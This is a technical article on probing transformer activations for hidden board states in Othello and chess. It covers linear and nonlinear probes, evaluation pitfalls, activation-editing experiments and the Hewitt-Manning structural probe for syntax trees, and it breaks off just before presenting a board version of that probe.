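# Reading board states from transformer activations: linear and distance-matching probes, and how to validate them

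## What a board-state probe is and how it is scored

A board-state probe is a small statistical model that predicts the position on a game board from a neural network's activations. The network was trained only to predict the next move in game records, which list the moves but don't show the board. If a probe can recover the board accurately, that is some evidence that the network has learned to represent the process that generates the moves, rather than a long list of correlations between them.

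Board games suit this question because their rules are exact. A short program can compute the true position after any list of moves, so researchers can check every prediction. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, 2021) trained a network on chess moves written like e2e4 (from square e2 to square e4) and tested its outputs by checking whether it named legal destinations for a given piece. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) used probes to read a network's internal activations, working with the simpler game of Othello.

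### The network and the hidden board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It takes the sequence of squares played so far and outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares as the next move. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to imitate, so the network only has to learn which moves are legal.

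Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following a single token through it. The network first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in Othello-GPT) that also carries information about the token's position in the sequence. This vector passes through a stack of blocks, eight in Othello-GPT. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes only the current token's vector. Each layer takes the running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its result back into it. After the last block, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

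Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one place in the input. Attention covers only the current and earlier places, so the activation at the twentieth move depends only on the first twenty moves. It is therefore natural to pair that activation with the board after twenty moves.

That board is latent, meaning that the moves determine it but the move list does not contain it. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with a rule δ that takes a state and a move to the next state. Then S₁ = δ(S₀, a₁), S₂ = δ(S₁, a₂) and so on, so the starting state and the list of moves determine the last state. In Othello, for example, Black may begin at E3. The move puts a black disc on E3 and turns the white disc on E4 black, but the record contains only the token for E3. No later move can add a token for E4, because the four central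 squares are never played.

Whether a square is occupied is much easier to work out from the moves than the colour of its disc. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the moves can express this. The disc's colour depends on every later move that trapped it, and on the colours of its neighbours at the time.

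### Fitting a probe

To build a probe, first freeze the network, so that none of its weights change from here on. Run recorded games through it and store the activation h at a chosen layer after each move. Replay the same games in an ordinary Othello program to obtain the true boards. Then, for each square, fit the map

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with three rows of 512 numbers, b holds three more numbers, and p gives probabilities for three labels: empty, mine and theirs. "Mine" is a disc belonging to the player about to move. (Black and white would describe the board just as fully, but the choice between these labelling schemes decided whether linear probes worked well on Othello-GPT.)

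Suppose the three scores in Wh + b for one square are 4 for empty, 1 for mine and 0 for theirs. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The penalty is −ln 0.936, or about 0.07, if the square is empty, and −ln 0.017, or about 4.1, if it holds an opposing disc. Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b to minimize the average penalty over the training boards.

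This is a linear probe: one affine map, with softmax only converting its scores into probabilities. Each row of W is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the probe predicts the label whose row has the largest dot product with the activation after adding the bias b. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer in between. Li and colleagues used p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer makes the probe more flexible, but the probe may then compute the label itself instead of reading it from the activation. For example, suppose two of the numbers in h are each either 0 or 1, and the label is whether they match. A linear probe fails because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates matches from mismatches. A probe with a few hidden units succeeds, but only by comparing the two numbers itself, since the activation doesn't contain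 the result of the comparison.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe a full probing recipe for Othello-GPT in *From States to Dynamics*. They ran 20,000 games through the network and kept 58 token positions from each, dropping the first because its activation norm is abnormally large (about 300, against 23 elsewhere). This gave them 1,160,000 pairs of activation and board state. They read the residual stream after the sixth of the eight blocks, where the probe does about as well as it does after the two later ones. The linear probe has 98,304 weights (64 squares × 3 labels × 512 activation dimensions). They trained it on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 15%. It labelled 99.37% of squares in the test games correctly.

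In Othello, a player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the game records do not mark this. Counting moves to work out whose turn it is would therefore mislabel every disc after a forfeit, so Cao and colleagues determine the player to move from the replay.

Chess needs a larger probe because a square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either color, which makes 13 labels. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on chess records one character at a time and fitted a 512×13 table of weights for each square, with one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. He fitted the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, none of which the network had trained on. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. When a move spans several tokens, researchers must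 also choose which token's activation to pair with the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, study chess networks that use two or three tokens per move, and they fit and test their probes only on the token that completes a move.

### Splitting by game

The test data must consist of whole games that the probe did not train on, because consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical. They share every move but the last, and their boards differ only by one new disc and the discs it flipped. Under a random 80/20 split of individual positions, a test position in the middle of a game has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A probe with enough weights can then score well by recalling the neighbour's board, so its accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it does on a new game.

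Li and colleagues split pairs of activation and square label 80/20 at random, rather than by game. This weakens their results, especially for the nonlinear probes, which have more capacity to memorise. The general finding still holds, because Cao and colleagues kept each game on one side of the split and read the board of the same network at above 99%.

Separate games can still overlap because people often play the same openings. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured this overlap in a task with the same testing problem: instead of fitting probes, they trained networks directly to output the complete chess state after every move. In their human test games, 17.24% of positions came from a sequence of moves that also began some training game, compared with 1.22% in games of random legal moves. Dropping the repeated sequences barely changed the results of their largest networks,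 which still got at least 99.93% of human-game states entirely right.

The kind of game had a larger effect on accuracy. The largest transformer got 99.96% of states right in human games and 97.38% in random games cut to the same lengths. A probe's score likewise applies only to the kind of game used to test it.

The same dependence between neighbouring positions affects error bars, because a million activations from 20,000 games provide fewer than a million independent observations. Walker and Lyons account for this by resampling complete games when they compute confidence intervals.

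### What the percentages measure

Square accuracy is the share of individual squares that the probe labels correctly. Most reported figures for board probes, including the 99.37% and the 99.6% above, are square accuracies. Whole-board accuracy is much stricter: it is the share of positions in which all 64 squares are correct. Harang and colleagues point out that a predicted board with a missing king, which is not a possible chess position, can still have a square accuracy over 98%, since 63 of its 64 squares are right.

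If errors were independent and equally likely on every square, a square accuracy of a would give a whole-board accuracy of a⁶⁴. That is about 53% when square accuracy is 99%, and about 27% when it is 98%. Without independence, square accuracy only limits whole-board accuracy to a range. Whole-board accuracy is lowest when the errors are spread over as many boards as possible and highest when they are concentrated on as few as possible.

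| Square accuracy | Wrong squares per board, on average | Whole boards right, if errors are independent | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.28 | 27% | 0% to 98% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 53% | 36% to 99% |
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% to 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | 94% to 99.9% |

Real errors are not independent across squares. A single Othello move can flip a whole line of discs, so if the activation doesn't reflect the flip, the probe will get several squares wrong at once. A misplaced chess piece usually produces two errors, one on the square it left and one on the square it reached. Difficulty also varies over a game. If per-square accuracy is 100% on half of all positions and 98% on the other half, the average is 99%, but about 64% of boards are perfect, compared with 53% if every square had an independent 99% chance of being right.

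In Walker and Lyons's networks, complete-state accuracy can be higher or lower than it would be if label errors were independent. Their chess state has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for information such as castling rights and move counters. On random games, a transformer with 18 million parameters got 99.05% of labels and 59.45% of complete states right, where independence would predict about 49% of complete states. Late in long games, between steps 400 and 420, their largest transformer got 96.04% of labels right but only 0.04% of complete states, where independence would predict about 5%. A single label that is wrong in every position, such as a move counter, lowers label accuracy by just over one percentage point but reduces complete-state accuracy to zero.

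Assuming that errors on different squares are independent sometimes gives a close estimate of whole-board accuracy. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) describes software that reads chess positions from pictures and gets 99.57% of squares and 76.61% of boards correct. Independent errors would give 76% of boards. Misreading one piece in a picture presumably has little to do with misreading another. The same reasoning doesn't apply to positions worked out from move lists, so the only safe way to learn a probe's whole-board accuracy is to count the boards it gets entirely right.

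Square accuracy also needs a baseline, because many squares are easy to predict. The most-common-class baseline is the accuracy from giving every square the most frequent label. In Othello that label is "empty", and Li and colleagues report a baseline of 52.95%. In chess this baseline is at least 50%, because the game starts with 32 of 64 squares empty and captures only add to them. A chess probe with 75% square accuracy therefore closes at most half the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

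Average accuracy can hide a probe's failure on rare labels. When the board has one black queen, a probe that always predicts "no black queen" is correct on 63 of the 64 squares. The F1 score reveals this failure by combining precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it detects. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This probe never detects the queen, so its F1 is zero.

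High accuracy can hide poor performance on some labels. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a probe for the contents of boxes described in a text. Its accuracy was 88%, but for the label "present" its precision was 13% and its recall 29%, an F1 of about 0.18. In chess, Karvonen fitted probes to networks with random, untrained weights and got a square accuracy of about 75%, with an F1 of 0.82 for empty squares and below 0.5 for bishops. For the trained networks, F1 was above 0.97 for every kind of piece. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) leaves out empty squares when scoring reconstructed boards.

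These measures apply to probes that label squares one at a time. A probe that picks a complete board from a list of candidates needs a different score, nearest-state accuracy, which depends on which boards are on the list.

### Three claims

What does a high score on unseen games establish? Researchers have used such scores to support three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the activation contains information about the board. This is almost trivial, because the moves determine the board, so a network that merely stored its input would have all the information there is. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the general result that no internal representation carries more information about a target than its input does. A more interesting claim is that a probe as simple as a linear map can read the board from the activation. A high score on held-out games establishes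 this for games of the kind tested, but a low score establishes much less, because the board may be encoded under other labels or in a form the probe cannot express.

A stronger claim is that the model computed the board. Karvonen argues that an accurate linear probe shows the network transformed the input, because the board is not a linear function of the input and a linear probe has little capacity. This argument holds for the complete board, but a linear function of the moves may still get a large share of the squares right, as it does for occupancy in Othello. Probes on untrained chess networks also reach 75% without any learned computation. The model's contribution is therefore the accuracy that remains after subtracting what the moves already reveal and what the probe could learn by itself. Researchers measure the latter with control tasks, in which the labels are made up.

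The strongest claim is that the model uses the board when it predicts a move, and probe accuracy is the wrong kind of evidence for it. Balogh and Jelasity observe that probes are built to find out whether and how a network encodes information, and that how the network uses it is a separate question. A probe's score doesn't depend on any layer after the one it reads, so scrambling every weight in the later layers would ruin the network's predictions but leave the score unchanged. To show that the model uses the board, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the activation so that it encodes a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to fit.

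## Othello-GPT: a board that became linear when relabelled

Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT's activations when the squares are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Researchers found this in 2023, a year after linear probes had seemed unable to read the board from the same network. Researchers also edited the activations to encode a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit it.

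### Why flips make the board nonlinear

Black moves first, and the game ends when neither player can move. A single move flips every line of trapped discs that runs from the new disc in any of the eight directions.

Li and colleagues describe the legality of a move as an OR of ANDs. A move is legal if, along at least one of the eight lines from the new disc, there are opposing discs next to it and one of the player's own discs behind them. Flips have the same structure, so no linear function of the moves can compute them.

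To see why, suppose a white disc has four empty squares around it: left, right, above and below. Black traps the disc by playing left and right, or above and below, but not by playing left and above, or right and below. A linear function would add a fixed number for each of these moves played (L, R, A or B) to a constant k for the rest of the game, and label the disc black if the total is positive. The two trapping pairs require L + R + k > 0 and A + B + k > 0, so L + R + A + B + 2k must be positive. The other two pairs require L + A + k < 0 and R + B + k < 0, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible.

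A linear function can still get many squares right, for example by giving each disc the colour it had when a player placed it. Garg uses this shortcut as a baseline for Othello probes.

### The probes of 2022

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on their 20 million random games and another on about 80% of 140,000 games between human players. They gave neither version any information about the board's layout. Each square is a numbered token, so the network has to learn from the games that C4 is next to B4.

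The version trained on random games learned the rules well. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. That network's top move was illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

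Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. This rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58, even though the network nearly always ranks a legal move first.

Li and colleagues looked for the board by fitting 64 three-way probes at each layer, one per square, with the labels black, white and empty. They report 52.95% for always guessing "empty", but this is the error rate, so the baseline accuracy is about 47%. (A footnote in their paper swaps the two figures.) The count of empty squares confirms this, since 60 − t squares are empty after t moves, which averages about 30 of the 64 over a game.

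The linear probes' error never fell below 20% on the trained network and was between 26.7% and 28.9% on an untrained one, so training had made little difference to what a linear probe could read. After the seventh block, the nonlinear probes' error was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. Across fits with 100 random seeds, these rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points.

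The untrained network is an important control because a nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself. After the seventh block, adding the hidden layer to the probe cut the error only from 28.7% to 26.2% on the untrained network, but from 22.2% to 1.7% on the trained one. So a hidden layer of this size cannot compute the board from any activation that preserves some of the moves. The hidden layer could still be finishing a computation that the trained network had almost completed, but Li and colleagues concluded instead that the network's own representation was nonlinear.

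### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with the labels mine, yours and empty. They trained a linear probe for each layer on up to 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 training samples were enough, and tested it on 1,000 other games. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

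They compared this with four baselines. Two were the earlier kinds of probe, with black and white labels. The linear one levelled off at about 75%, and the nonlinear one peaked at 98.7%. The third ignored the network and predicted each square's most common colour at that point in the game, which was right 61.8% of the time. The fourth was a linear probe on an untrained network. Its score of 34% to 37% is hard to accept, because always answering "empty" would score about 47%. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from linear probes on an untrained network, which is the safer baseline.

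Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-block network and found the same difference between the labels. Their linear probes stayed at about 75% accuracy when pieces were labelled black and white, but rose from 90.8% after the first block to 99.5% after the sixth when pieces were labelled mine and yours.

The table below shows square accuracy by depth. The first three percentage columns are Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies, and the last is Nanda and colleagues' result.

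| After block | Black/white, linear | Black/white, nonlinear | Black/white, nonlinear, untrained network | Mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.7% | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 74.6% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 74.5% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 96.6% | 74.2% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 98.2% | 73.8% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 98.3% | 73.8% | 99.6% |
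| 8 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 73.6% | 99.5% |

Nanda and colleagues' mine/yours results must start after the first block, although their columns are numbered from 0, which normally means the input to that block. That input holds only the latest move and its place in the list, so no probe could recover 90.9% of the board from it. Hazineh and colleagues' nearly identical figures confirm this.

### Why one linear map reads only the relative labels

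Let c be the colour of a square: +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Let s be the turn: +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The relative label is their product, r = sc, which is +1 for discs of the player to move ("mine"), −1 for the opponent's ("theirs") and 0 for empty squares. If a disc keeps its colour, its relative label therefore changes sign every time the turn changes.

Suppose the activation encodes r along one direction and s along another. A linear probe for the relative label only needs to measure the activation along the first direction. A probe for the absolute colour, c = sr, would have to multiply the two quantities, but a linear probe can only compute a score of the form ar + bs + k.

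No such score separates black discs from white ones. A black disc has r and s both equal to +1 or both equal to −1, so its score is a + b + k or −a − b + k, which average to k. A white disc has r and s of opposite signs, so its score is −a + b + k or a − b + k, which also average to k. If a threshold separated the black scores from the white scores, the two averages would differ.

Empty squares don't cause this problem because they look the same to both players. A linear black/white probe can therefore get the empty squares right, about 47% of the total, and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of about 73.5%. The measured accuracies are only slightly higher, and Garg attributes the linear black/white score to disc placement alone.

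A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication with two hidden units per square:

c = ReLU(r + s) + ReLU(−r − s) − 1

This formula gives +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, whoever is to move. The nonlinear probes of 2022 probably computed something similar. If so, the network had already done the hard part, computing which discs flip, and the probe only converted "mine" and "theirs" into black and white.

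This account requires the activations to encode whose turn it is as well. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and found that a linear probe identified the player to move with over 99% accuracy. When White was to move, adding the probe's "black to play" direction after the first block made the network predict Black's legal moves, plus two illegal ones in the example he shows. Probes on the later blocks showed the network building a board with most of the colours swapped.

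The attention layers provide evidence, independent of board probes, for relative encoding. Each layer has eight heads, and each head draws on its own selection of earlier tokens. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves. In the fourth block of Hazineh and colleagues' network, about 87% of the heads attended only to the current player's moves, and almost all the rest only to the opponent's.

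Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network marks squares as empty. The attention heads of the first block copy the tokens of earlier moves into the current activation, and these copies point almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction (their average cosine similarity is −0.862, and −1 would be exactly opposite). A probe could tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before this layer and 98.9% after it. Colour takes more layers to become readable, since the accuracy of the three-way probe keeps rising until the seventh block. A linear probe could also identify from the activations which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of 0.97.

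Nanda and colleagues swapped the labels on alternate moves, without allowing for forced passes, whereas Baldwin determined whose turn it was from the game itself. Relative labels have since become standard. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses them for networks trained on altered rules, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses them for probes that treat the square and the colour as separate factors.

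### Editing the board

A probe can accurately read information that the network never uses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also warn that probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and showed that a linear map could closely align one model's activations with another's. They consider this stronger evidence for a board model than probing. But two models that had learned the same shallow statistics would also align, so alignment doesn't show what the models have in common. Editing the encoded board tests more directly whether the network uses it.

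Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probes. To flip the disc on one square, they computed how wrong the probe's answer was relative to the desired board B′, and moved the activation h in the direction that reduced this error:

h′ = h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Here L is the penalty used to train the probe, p(h) is the probe's prediction and α is the step size. The update works as it does in training, except that it changes the activation and leaves the probe fixed. They took several such steps at the latest move's position after the fourth block, ran the next block, edited again, and repeated this to the end of the network.

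They edited only the latest position, so attention still brings in information from earlier positions, where the activations reflect the old board. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth block, and the sixth block changed it back. The change held after they repeated the edit at later blocks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a more general reason for editing several layers: all the blocks share the residual stream, so the network may read and write the board at more than one depth.

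To score an edit, Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N highest-ranked moves. They counted one error for each illegal move in the network's list and one for each legal move missing from it. Suppose an edit changes the legal moves from C3, D6 and F5 to C3, D6 and G4. A network that still ranked the original three moves highest would make two errors, by including F5 and leaving out G4.

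Nanda and colleagues used the same measure with a much simpler edit, h′ = h + αd, where h is the activation and d is the linear probe's direction for mine, yours or empty on the chosen square. For example, if the probe's score w·h is −1, adding 2w/|w|² to h raises it to +1. They added the direction at every layer. They flipped discs this way and also erased them by adding the "empty" direction.

The table below gives the number of errors per case, each averaged over 1,000 cases. The "Without edit" column compares the network's original predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

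| Source | Edit | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Flip by gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Flip by gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip by vector addition | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase by gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase by vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

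The network's list always has N moves, so each illegal move in it takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the cases had no errors, and an average of 0.02 means that at least 99% had none.

No sequence of legal moves can produce the unreachable boards, so the network could not have learned their legal moves from training examples. Its predictions were still just as accurate on these boards. Erasing a disc is a similar test, because the move list still contains the token for that square. The later blocks evidently compute legal moves from the encoded squares, even when the combination of squares is impossible.

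Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of one chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move was legal along two lines, the network still predicted it after one line was edited, as expected, since either line alone makes the move legal.

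Linear edits can spill over to other squares. Adding αd to the activation changes another square's score by αd·w₂, where w₂ is that square's probe direction, so the score stays the same only if d and w₂ are at right angles. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit meant to turn A1 from white to black also turned B2 black. Changing A1 alone should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability, which is consistent with both squares having changed. The example alone doesn't show whether the network's own directions for A1 and B2 overlap or the probe had picked up a correlation between the two squares.

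### Late layers and shallow networks

A probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether editing that layer will work. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on the game ending in the second move, and changed the activation to encode the board that the first move would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its outputs should resemble those it gives after the first move. They measured this resemblance by cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

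The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished computing the board by its middle layers and mostly uses it there to choose moves. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that their own edits failed at the deepest layers because too little computation remained for the network to adapt to the new board. After the eighth block only a linear map remains, which cannot compute legal moves from the board for the same reason that it cannot compute flips from the moves.

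Baldwin found the same mismatch when he replaced the whole board. He used the inverse of the probe's map to convert a board from another game into an activation, then overwrote the network's activation with it. In about 28,000 tests, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when he did this after the fourth or fifth block, although the probe was most accurate after the sixth. When he overwrote the activation too early, the later blocks mostly restored the original board.

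Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one block and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-block networks about as well as from the first block of the eight-block network, where their accuracy was 90.8% of squares. Edits to the one-block networks did not change the predicted moves the way they should have if the networks used the board. But a network with four blocks and one head responded to edits much like the eight-block network.

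They conclude that the shallow networks encode the board without using it. This is a useful warning about probes, but the edits are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If the edit is made after the only block, just the final linear map remains, so the edit would fail for the same reason as one made after the eighth block of the large network. A probe with 90.8% accuracy also gets about six squares wrong per board, so the experimenter is editing an inaccurate board. The result shows that a one-block network doesn't compute a board and then derive the legal moves from it, which a single block could hardly do anyway.

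Even the full network doesn't always rely on a fully computed board state. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probe gets all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's output map, applied directly to that layer, gives the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves playable. When most of the board is full, a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it.

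But the network still used the board. In 1,000 cases from after move 30, editing the board representation reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Hazineh and colleagues found much weaker effects late in the game, perhaps because they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited several. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of predicting legal moves.

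### Removing the probe's directions and refitting

A successful edit shows that the network uses the board state encoded along the probe's directions, but the same layer could hold a second copy that the probe did not find. Singh, Wen and colleagues tested for such a copy in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They used 50,000 games to fit a linear probe for each square after the sixth block, and the probes scored 99.4% on 10,000 test games. Then, for each square, they removed from the activations everything the probe had used and fitted a new probe to what was left.

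The probe's output for each square depends on only two directions in the activation. The probe computes three scores, but softmax uses only the differences between them, and two differences, such as mine minus empty and theirs minus empty, determine the third. Singh and colleagues set the activation's components along these two directions to zero, leaving 510 of the 512 dimensions unchanged. The refitted probe scored 33%, which they describe as no better than random, and they concluded that the board representation is unique.

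If the 33% is reliable, the activation contains no second linear copy of a square's state. Such a copy would have survived the removal, and the new probe would have found it.

The 33% figure is odd, though, because the refitted probe should have been able to do at least as well as one that always answered "empty", which would get about 47% of squares right. A probe that knew only the square and the move number could get about 62%, as Nanda and colleagues' baseline shows. A score of 33% would make sense if Singh and colleagues averaged the accuracies for the three labels, since a probe that always gives the same answer then gets one label in three right, but they don't explain how they calculated it. The drop from 99.4% is large under either method, but without knowing which they used, it's hard to tell whether any information about the square was left.

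The test also covers only what a linear probe can find at one layer and one position. The square's state could still be present in nonlinear form, as the absolute colours are in the original activation. The test would also miss copies at other layers and earlier positions, which are the ones most likely to undo an edit. Singh and colleagues did not run the rest of the network on the altered activations in this test, so it doesn't show whether the network depends on the directions they removed. The evidence for that comes from the editing experiments.

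## Syntax trees and the distance-matching probe, applied to boards

Unlike the Othello probes, which label each square separately, a distance-matching probe treats the board as a whole. It is a linear map fitted so that distances between projected activations match distances between the true board states. The idea comes from research on grammar. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) used this kind of probe, which it called a "structural probe", to test whether language models represent the grammatical structure of whole sentences.

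### Distances in a syntax tree

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "the chef tasted the soup", the root is "tasted". "Chef" and "soup" both depend on it, and each "the" depends on the noun that follows. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "chef" and "soup" are two links apart, and the first "the" is three links from "soup". These distances determine the links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

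Hewitt and Manning ran sentences through a frozen language model and kept one activation h for each word. They then looked for a single matrix B such that, for every pair of words i and j in every sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the distance in the tree. To fit B, they minimized this loss, summed over the training sentences:

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n², the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating the fit.

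Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason to do so. If "tasted" is at the origin and each of the four links is a unit vector at right angles to the others, every other word can be placed at the sum of the links that connect it to "tasted". Two words then differ by one unit vector for each link on the path between them, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is the number of links on that path. Unsquared distances can't fit every tree. If a word has three dependents, each is 1 away from it and 2 away from the other dependents. The word would have to lie halfway between each pair of dependents, which is impossible for three different points.

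B has k rows, so it projects activations into k dimensions and has rank at most k. Fitting the tree distances of an n-word sentence exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, one per link. In BERT-large, one of the models Hewitt and Manning studied, activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a square B has about a million weights. They varied k and found no gain beyond 64 or 128. Tree distances therefore occupy a small part of the activation space, and 64 dimensions are enough to fit any one sentence of up to 65 words exactly.

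### Scores and baselines

To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They measured the share of true links it contained and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They tested BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and ELMo, an older model whose recurrent layers process a sentence one word at a time. The sentences came from an annotated collection of Wall Street Journal articles.

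| Input to the tree | True links recovered | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Word vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Word vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
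| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The chain is a strong baseline because many links join neighbouring words. In the sentence about the chef, it recovers three of the four links. The untrained recurrent layer is a stronger baseline, and it gives the fairest measure of what training contributed to ELMo because it is the same size as ELMo's own layer. ELMo scores 17.2 percentage points higher. The comparison is less exact for BERT because Hewitt and Manning did not test an untrained BERT.

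They describe the result as evidence that the models embed entire syntax trees, but recovering 82.5% of links falls well short of recovering entire trees. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so if errors were independent, only about 3% of such trees would be completely right.

The average also hides large differences between links. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) fitted structural probes to BERT and two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were three words apart. The fitted map did much better overall than distances between raw activations, but no better for the most deeply nested words.

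Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately, with k = 64. In all five models they tested, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. None of their results appeared in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the results depend on word order and not just on which words tend to occur together. An equivalent analysis for Othello would separately score empty squares, discs that have never flipped and discs that have flipped several times.

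Structural probes may pick up meaning as well as grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones without changing the grammar. One baseline used the most frequent links for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2's correlation of 0.580 was slightly below the chain baseline's 0.584. They note that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, which they had trained only on ordinary sentences.

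### From trees to boards

Hewitt and Manning suggested using their structural probe to look for other kinds of graph in representations of language. No published study appears to have fitted this probe to game boards, or to have scored a board probe by the nearest state. Li and colleagues cite the structural probe but do not use it. The method below is therefore derived from Hewitt and Manning's, and "nearest-state accuracy" is only a descriptive name.

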